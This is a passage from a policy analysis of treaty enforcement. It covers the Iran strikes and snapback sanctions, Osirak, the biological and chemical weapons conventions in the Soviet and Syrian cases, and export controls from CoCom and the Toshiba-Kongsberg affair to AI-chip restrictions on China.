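Israel's government argued that Iran was close to a bomb. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one, although it had more enriched uranium than any other country without nuclear weapons. The strikes were therefore preventive, meant to remove a capability that Iran might use later. Trump said they had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months.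 The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated a delay of up to two years.

On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will avoid inspections that could help an enemy choose targets, and Iran now had a strong reason to do so. In late June, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

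### The sanctions come back

Britain, France and Germany now had to decide whether to trigger snapback before it expired in October. Russia would also hold the Council's presidency that month and could have tried to delay the procedure. The three countries gave notice on 28 August but offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran reached a new agreement with the IAEA on inspections in September, but the Europeans did not think it was enough.

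South Korea, as the Council's president, proposed the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Only four of the fifteen members voted for it on 19 September, so it failed without a veto. A week later, the Council also voted down a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the relief by six months, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) gives the proposed end date as 18 April 2026, with a further extension possible. The old sanctions returned on 28 September.

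The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records both sides' legal arguments. Russia and Iran said the Europeans could not invoke a deal they had failed to keep, and together with China called the notice "null and void". The Europeans answered that Iran was failing to keep its commitments and that their notice had followed the resolution "to the letter". The report also cites the IAEA's finding that Iran's uranium stock was nearly fifty times the limit. The Europeans have the stronger case on the text, since the resolution requires only notice from a participant and none of the three had formally left the deal. Iran's complaint is stronger on fairness, because the trade it had been promised never came.

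Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how Russia and China can obstruct enforcement even though they lost their veto over the sanctions themselves. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either country can block its reports, its list of targets and the appointment of its experts. In March 2026 the United States called a briefing on the committee's work. Russia and China objected, but they could not veto a procedural question and lost the vote 11 to 2. The committee still had no chair or experts after the vote.

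The quarrel spread to other sanctions. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (The National, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Council still had not agreed on who would lead any of its committees that year, the longest such delay in its history. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the United States had accused Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and delivering attack helicopters to it in January 2026, in breach of the restored resolutions.

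Snapback led the EU to reimpose its own ban on Iranian oil and its banking sanctions, and gave any government that wanted to restrict trade with Iran a legal basis for doing so. But most of Iran's oil already went to China, which did not recognise the sanctions, and the UN resolutions had never banned oil sales. The drafters could have reduced the damage by making the committee's chair and experts return by default as well, although this would not have made Russia stop trading arms.

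### War, and an unfinished deal

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In 2015 Iran's delegate at the UN had cited Khamenei's declaration against nuclear weapons as proof of the country's intentions.

The harm from this attempt at enforcement spread far beyond the states that had chosen it. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passed. In March, the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. In April, China and Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting ships in the strait. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, but the Americans kept up a naval blockade of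 Iranian ports.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports, from a draft that American officials read to journalists, that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that the IAEA would supervise the dilution on Iranian soil and that the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. Iran would therefore give up its best bargaining chip, which it could not quickly restore, in return for waivers that a president could withdraw, as Trump did in 2018.

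The talks then stalled. In September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. In early December both sides were still exchanging strikes, on a smaller scale than in the spring, and the blockade continued.

### What inspectors can still see

Iran has refused all access to the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the first attacks had missed. By November 2026, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). At the agency's board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

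The most important unknown is what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, but the IAEA cannot establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms survived in the tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz, Radio Farda (2026) reports. That would be enough for four or five bombs after further enrichment. Iran's security chief insists that the country will not send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

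Iran is still a member of the NPT. Its legislators submitted a bill to leave in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November they debated a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that later that month the head of a parliamentary committee said several drafts were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leaders. The threat to leave is useful to Iran while it negotiates, so the bills do not prove it intends to leave. If it leaves, its treaty duty to admit inspectors will end when the notice period does.

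The Western powers consider the UN sanctions in force, while Russia and China consider them void. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that this was the first referral in 20 years and that the Russian and Chinese vetoes made new penalties unlikely. The next day, Russia's ambassador said his country would not let anyone reimpose sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The UN's Iran sanctions committee still had no chair or experts.

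### What bombing taught Iraq

Defenders of preventive strikes often cite Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq. Israel destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making that war easier to fight.

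Research on the Iraqi programme has cast doubt on this success. In a 2005 article on Osirak, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. He cited estimates that after the attack, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision or an organised programme. The attack prompted Saddam to start a secret programme, and he released a physicist from detention to lead it.

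The strike also forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq was still on the threshold of a bomb by 1991. Inspectors did not discover the enrichment work until after the Gulf War. The bombing had helped to create this programme, which ended only with the war and the inspections that followed.

A strike can therefore reduce the risk of a bomb in the next few years but increase it over a longer period. Suppose a state could build a bomb in two years and has a 20 percent chance of trying. After a strike it would need six years, but the chance that it tries would rise to 80 percent. The strike cuts the risk of a bomb within five years from 20 percent to zero, but raises the risk within ten years from 20 to 80 percent. Those who order the strike have to use the extra years to reach a settlement, or be ready to strike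 again.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria went differently from its strike on Osirak. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, did not try again before its civil war began in 2011. It depended on a foreign supplier and had few experts of its own, so it could not easily start over. Strikes probably work best on programmes like Syria's, with one vital building and no stock of material.

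Iran in 2025 was nearly the opposite case. It had thousands of trained people, its own centrifuge factories and enough enriched uranium for several bombs. The United States and Israel have tried to compensate with repeated attacks, which nobody did to Iraq between 1981 and 1991. They also have far better intelligence on Iran than Israel had on Iraq. If they can find and destroy each new plant, Iran may never complete a bomb, however much it wants one. But a small enrichment plant is easier to hide than a reactor, and the attackers now have to look for it without inspectors. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the agency's board in June that the war had harmed the safeguards system (IAEA 2026).

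Other governments could draw different lessons from the strikes, depending on how advanced their own nuclear programmes are. A government that has barely begun has seen that Israel and the United States will use force, which raises the penalty it can expect for going further. But if a government already has most of what it needs for a bomb, it may conclude that the dangerous place to stop is just short of one, because Iran was bombed twice when it had no weapon, while nobody attacks North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. No government has publicly reached that conclusion and acted on it, but eighteen months is too short a time to expect one to.

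The evidence from Iran supports less than either side claims. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, and there is no public evidence that Iran has built a weapon since. But no one outside Iran can rule out that it has moved its surviving uranium to a plant inspectors have never seen. Iraq's secret programme stayed hidden for ten years after the Osirak strike, so the lack of a visible Iranian bomb in late 2026 is weak evidence that the strikes on Iran worked.

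## The chemical and biological weapons bans

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The NPT, by contrast, still obliges Iran to admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites, though Iran has kept them out. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological treaty for well over a decade. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own penalties and a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but Syria repeatedly broke the treaty while inspectors were working in the country.

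| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | None | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Inspections on suspicion | None | Any site, at any member's request |
| The treaty's own penalties | None | Suspension of rights, recommended collective measures |
| Trade with non-members | No special limits | Banned or restricted for listed chemicals |
| Last resort | Complaint to the Security Council | Referral to the Security Council and General Assembly |

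### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme it had just promised to end. Its main new organisation, Biopreparat, passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and some of its institutes did make them. At its height, the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at several dozen sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, who once ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a 220-day wartime campaign. Satellites were little help to foreign governments, because the same fermenters can grow vaccines and weapons.

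In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but several respected American scientists found the meat story plausible for years. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson settled the question by mapping where the victims had been on a single day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

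By then, scientists from the programme had disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibekov, who had become Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's account, the British and American governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Foreign inspectors never got into the military laboratories, and the United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme.

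The Soviet Union faced no penalty, even though the United States could have punished it without the Security Council, where Moscow could veto any complaint. In January 1980, nine months after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, President Carter cut off most grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The whole world could see the invasion, but nobody could prove what had happened in Sverdlovsk. In the single gamble, if the chance of detection is 0.05, deterring a state that would gain 2 takes a penalty of 40, and no government could threaten one that large.

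Proof might not have led to punishment either. When Britain and the United States finally had it, they kept fairly quiet, because they wanted Gorbachev to survive and to sign treaties on other weapons. Still, exposure alone got experts into places that had been closed to foreigners, which ten years of suspicion had not done. (The Soviet collapse helped too.)

Inspectors might also have reassured the Soviet side. Alibekov later wrote that he had taken for granted that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. To people who thought as he did, the situation looked more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty gave them no way to check whether the Americans were complying.

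In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspectors. The draft also had an article on penalties, which it described as "measures to redress a situation and to ensure compliance". *Article V* (Sims, 1999) examined that article for a project on strengthening the treaty. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose secrets without catching violators. No member used the treaty's complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

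### What the OPCW can do

The chemical treaty requires members to declare their weapons and destroy them under inspection. The OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections by 2019, according to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Inspectors can count all declared weapons, but they have to rely on spot checks for the chemical industry because too many ordinary plants handle chemicals with a possible military use. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023.

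If a member breaks the rules, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can set a deadline for it to comply. If it misses the deadline, the full conference of members can act under Article XII. The conference can suspend the violator's rights until it complies, recommend "collective measures" to the other members in serious cases, and refer the gravest cases to the UN. No member has a veto. The Council decides by a two-thirds majority, and the conference can vote by the same majority if it fails to reach consensus.

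For more than twenty years the members did not use Article XII. They treated late declarations and missing laws as problems for technical assistance, an approach Trapp thinks worked reasonably well, if slowly. When the two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, were about to miss the final deadline for destroying their stocks, other members briefly discussed using Article XII but decided it would be unwise. That was sensible, since both countries were destroying their weapons openly and had little to gain from the delay.

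### A weaker trade ban than Montreal's

The chemical treaty also limits trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with them, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered a second list of chemicals, which have some commercial uses. Members can still export a third group, which industry uses in bulk, to non-members if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes.

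The limits gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty. American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. That sum was only about 1 percent of American chemical exports, but the prospect of losing it led a powerful industry to support ratification. Tucker reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty had 143 members by early 2001. It now has 193.

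Most of those countries had no chemical weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining. The inducement had much less effect on the states that most worried the negotiators. Tucker's list of outsiders in 2001 included Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea, Egypt and Israel. Libya joined as part of its 2003 bargain, Iraq after an invasion and Syria under threat of attack. The other three are still outside, along with South Sudan. A government that thinks it needs nerve gas to deter a stronger neighbour will not give it up to keep its supply of solvents and flame retardants.

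The limits also did not reliably keep the ingredients for chemical weapons from such governments. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany licensed the export to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of fluorine compounds, none of which were on the treaty's lists. These compounds have many civilian uses but can also be used to make sarin, a nerve agent.

### Ghouta and the surrendered stocks

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He prepared air strikes, but the British Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama decided to seek approval from Congress first. He seemed likely to lose that vote.

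Before Congress could vote, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the treaty and give up its arsenal. President Bashar al-Assad's government acceded in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during the war, and an American ship destroyed the most dangerous at sea. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, calls this an extraordinary feat and notes that Syria gave in "under the threat of serious U.S. military action". Trapp also rejects the official line that Syria joined voluntarily.

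The threat worked although Obama was far from certain to carry it out. Assad may have thought even a modest chance of American bombing was too great a risk while rebels held the suburbs of his capital. Russia, his main ally, also wanted to prevent the strikes and had the influence to make him accept the deal. Assad also had unusually good assurance that the United States would not attack if he complied. Obama wanted him gone but kept that demand separate from the demand that he give up his chemical weapons, and the plan made the United States depend on Assad's government to pack and escort the shipments.

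### Why the attacks went on

In April 2014, before the last shipment of Syria's declared chemicals had left, there were reports of helicopters dropping chlorine on villages. Syria did not have to declare its chlorine, a common industrial chemical, but the treaty bans using any chemical as a weapon. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, and in 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible. That team blamed the government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

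In Syria, the inspectors established who had used which chemical weapons, but the Security Council was unable to act on their findings. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. On 4 April that year, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the joint team's mandate.

The United States punished Syria without the Council's authorization. Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, it fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. Aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A year later, on 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France responded by firing more than 100 missiles at three sites.

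Greengarden cites a count of 336 chemical attacks during the war, about 98 percent of them by the government. The Western powers answered two of the government's attacks with force, or roughly one in 165. If every attack had carried that risk and was worth 0.1 to the government, only a strike that inflicted a loss of 16.5 or more would have deterred it. But the risk was uneven. Both strikes followed attacks that killed dozens of people at once, and Assad's commanders could infer that a cylinder of chlorine that killed two or three would bring only condemnation. Schelling called this use of small violations, each too minor to provoke retaliation, salami tactics.

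Greengarden concludes that the strikes did not deter Assad. That is plainly true of the 2017 strikes but harder to say of those in 2018, because Douma was the last large chemical attack of the war. However, the rebels in Douma surrendered the day after the attack, and the government was winning almost everywhere, so it also had less use for gas.

The American threat in 2013 led to the removal of the chemical stocks that Syria admitted to having. Chemical attacks continued, partly because the deal had replaced the demand that Syria stop using the weapons with a demand that it hand them over. By mid-2014 Syria appeared to have met that demand, and the threat had lapsed. Without the deal the war would probably have been worse, because the government would have kept hundreds of tonnes of ingredients for nerve agents, which are far deadlier than chlorine.

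### A suspended vote

Because of Russia's veto, OPCW members voted in 2018 to create their own investigation team. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had, but Syria missed the deadline.

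In April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. This was the first use of the treaty's Article XII, and it came seven years after the first reports of chlorine use. The penalty placed no burden on the other members and had very little effect on Syria, since they were already outvoting it. They could have gone further, perhaps by suspending the right to trade in certain chemicals, which Masterson lists among the privileges a violator might lose. But the treaty doesn't define those privileges, and too harsh a suspension might drive a state to leave. In 2023 the conference recommended that governments stop supplying Syria with chemicals and equipment useful for weapons.

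Russia has faced nothing comparable, although Western governments hold it responsible for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 with Novichok nerve agents. The OPCW confirmed the poison in both cases, but its investigation team's mandate covers only Syria, and member states have not tried to suspend Russia's rights.

### What turned up after Assad

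Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel immediately bombed suspected chemical weapons sites so that the new rulers could not inherit them. The new government let inspectors in, and they visited more than 20 sites from March 2025 onwards, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Assad's government had declared 26 locations. Newsday reports that the OPCW suspects about 100 more.

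In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in Syria. According to Army Times, the bombs were of the same kind as those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026), and was preparing a first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme (CNA, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In November the OPCW's head praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons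 from ousted regime*, 2026).

The finds confirm that the 2013 surrender was incomplete, as the OPCW had suspected for years. They do not yet show how much Assad kept. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration ever to be possible, partly because of the Israeli air strikes. Bombing a suspected store may keep the weapons from the next government, but it can also destroy the evidence of what was there. The war with Iran also forced the OPCW's team to leave Syria in March 2026.

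### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's most far-reaching provision is the challenge inspection, which at least one draft AI treaty copies. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, though none has ever done so. The other state has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so eleven members can save a request by not voting against it.

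The detailed rules make the procedure less threatening. The inspected state can propose a different boundary for the site and argue about it for days, and if there is still no agreement, its own boundary stands. The team then has 84 hours inside. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts discussed a hypothetical case. They thought a team could collect and analyse only about half a dozen samples on site. They also expected a guilty state to keep inspectors out of any building that held weapons, because refusing access would do it less political harm than being caught. They thought a team could hope to find at most a hint of a violation, "a whiff of cordite".

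A government that requests an inspection takes several risks and may gain little. It has to explain its suspicions, which may reveal its spies or its eavesdropping. The accused state may demand an inspection in return. This matters particularly to the United States, whose law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. American officials said around 2000 that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, but they never requested an inspection there. China, Russia, Iran and others have also argued that the accuser must first try every form of consultation, though the treaty only encourages this.

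An inspection that finds nothing may also be mistaken for proof of innocence. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that another has hidden weapons, and an inspection would have a 30 percent chance of finding them if they exist. After a clean result, the government should still be about 74 percent sure. But the accused state will announce that inspectors have cleared it, and governments that did not want to act will accept that claim.

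In Syria, members found it easier to create new missions than to use the treaty's own procedure, the challenge inspection. Trapp warns that nobody has agreed in advance on the rules or the standard of proof for such missions, so Russia and Syria could dispute every finding. The new missions were also slow. In January 2017, inspectors gave ten days' notice that they would visit a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and Syria then delayed them for almost four more weeks. They did not see every area, and neither that visit nor a second one found anything illegal. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired 76 missiles at the centre. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection, jointly so that no single country would face retaliation. An inspection might have shown whether Barzah was a weapons site, but Syria was already getting away with attacks that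 inspectors had traced to it.

The power to demand a sudden inspection may deter violations even though no member has used it. Fuhrmann's point about speeding tickets could apply, since a state that fears an inspection may never build a secret plant, and nobody will hear about it. A state that does plan one has to be able to clean it up in a few days, which raises the cost. But members have repeatedly accused each other of violations without asking for an inspection, so they cannot attribute the power's disuse to good behaviour. Tucker warned in 2001 that each year of disuse would make a first request more politically charged and raise the burden of proof. Masterson thinks Assad may have concluded from the lack of precedent that he could keep some weapons at little risk.

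The political scientists Nathan Busch and Joseph Pilat blame inspectorates for not using all their tools. A review of their book by NDU Press (2018) objects that using them all may go further than member states want. The objection is right about challenge inspections, because only a member government can request one. For more than ten years the OPCW told its members that Syria's declaration had gaps, and any of them could have requested a challenge inspection of a site there. The bombs and rockets that the Syrian government had hidden stayed where they were until it fell.

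## Export controls on strategic hardware: from CoCom to AI chips

Germany could license the sale of fluorine compounds to Syria because the chemical treaty's lists did not include them. Governments that want to keep a technology from a rival must agree on what to withhold, stop their own companies from selling it, and deal with partners that allow sales. The United States and its allies did this against the Soviet bloc through CoCom from 1949 to 1994. Since 2022 the United States has been trying to do the same against China with chips for training AI.

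### CoCom's veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, its founders probably never wrote their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and German officials thought CoCom would collapse if parliaments had to ratify it.

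CoCom kept separate lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. It embargoed 86 items in 1949, 285 during the Korean War and 118 by July 1958. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which every member had to approve. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although its own companies made about half of all requests.

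CoCom required unanimity, so any member could veto a sale, whereas a veto in the UN Security Council can protect a violator from sanctions. In the 1980s, an American panel argued in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that a single objection could also keep an item on the list when it was no longer worth controlling, and that members who disagreed would then enforce the ban laxly. A government could override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward cases to the committee.

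At first, CoCom depended on American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods, but no president ever did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Companies then did some of the policing, because they had a commercial reason to report competitors that broke the rules. This reduced second-order free riding, in which members leave enforcement to others.

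Most of CoCom's embargo applied whatever the Soviet Union did, but members could penalize it by withholding exceptions. They stopped granting exceptions for Soviet buyers after the invasion of Afghanistan. The United States dropped this no-exceptions policy in 1989, once Soviet troops had left.

### Submarine propellers

In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes machines two storeys high that could shape propellers nine metres across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. The Toshiba machines had nine, but the company told Japan's trade ministry that they had two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian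 state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for a simpler machine. The Soviet buyers paid $17.4 million for the first four machines and $10.7 million for four more in 1983.

An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal eventually informed CoCom. The Pentagon may also have inferred the sale from the quieter Soviet submarines. Japan reopened its investigation in April 1987, six years after the first order, and banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in exports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*, a Tokyo court fined the company only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary but charged only one of eight suspects before the two-year time limit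 for bringing charges ran out.

Toshiba Machine gained about $28 million in sales and lost about $100 million. Counting only sales, a company that foresaw the ban would have obeyed the export controls if it thought its chance of being caught was above 28 percent. But in 1981 Toshiba Machine had little reason to expect such a large penalty, so the punishment could deter only later sellers.

### Punishing the firms and sparing the allies

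The US Senate voted 92 to 5 in June 1987 to add a ban on Toshiba imports to a trade bill. American electronics companies that used Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban because they feared losing millions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). The Reagan administration also objected. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argues that automatic penalties on allied companies would invite retaliation and make foreign governments less willing to cooperate. It also warns that detailed standards would show exporters how to avoid punishment, and recommends vague ones with "the possibility of severe retribution".

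Congress settled for narrower penalties in 1988. For three years the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred federal agencies from buying from either company or its parent. An exemption covered contracts signed before 30 June 1987, according to TariffLens' *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception (19 CFR 12.142(b)(2))*.

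The penalties took effect in late December 1988, more than a year after Japan had raised its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. Norway had also announced tougher laws, so the threat of harsher American sanctions had already achieved much of its purpose. Washington needed Japan and Norway as allies against the Soviet navy and could hardly have expelled them from CoCom or cut off trade with them. Instead, it punished a few companies and left most of the enforcement to the Japanese and Norwegian governments.

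Enforcement was also selective. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, many of which ended up in military plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The American law named only Toshiba and Kongsberg companies. A French or Italian exporter could conclude that it would be punished only if it was caught in a case that made the news.

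### Wassenaar's veto

CoCom's members abolished it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1996 they and other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It is not aimed at a designated enemy. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the members agree by consensus on what to control, but each decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale.

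A Wassenaar member cannot stop another member's sale, but it can keep a new technology off the control list. CoCom's rule, by contrast, made it easy to refuse sales and hard to remove items from the list. Russia has been blocking additions to Wassenaar's list, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, and several major proposals have failed since 2022. Other members have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers at Wassenaar and then adopted them in their own laws.

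### Where the chip supply chain narrows

AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, using software from a few mostly American suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of the fast memory the chips need. Chatham House notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. A chipmaker without these machines can use older ones and expose each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

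The only maker of such machines is Dutch, so the Netherlands can deny them to China by refusing licences, and it has never allowed their export there. It gives up the revenue and risks retaliation, but no competitor can take the sale.

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, without first securing its allies' agreement. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026) describes how the Netherlands and Japan joined informally in January 2023 without publishing the terms. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, earned about 15 percent of its revenue in China, and Dutch officials pressed for a common European policy so that China could not single out the Netherlands for retaliation.

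The United States can also control goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence if it was made with American technology or with equipment based on that technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC has to comply. In December 2024 Washington extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Allies could therefore avoid American jurisdiction by enforcing the embargo themselves.

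The National Academies panel objected to an earlier version of this approach, American controls on re-exports. The controls offended allies by implying that Washington did not trust them, and they did little good when European companies could supply their own equally advanced goods. The second objection is weaker for AI chips because foreign factories cannot easily replace American tools, although the rule gives them a reason to seek substitutes over time.

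### Tightening and loosening

Washington has changed its policy repeatedly since 2022.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
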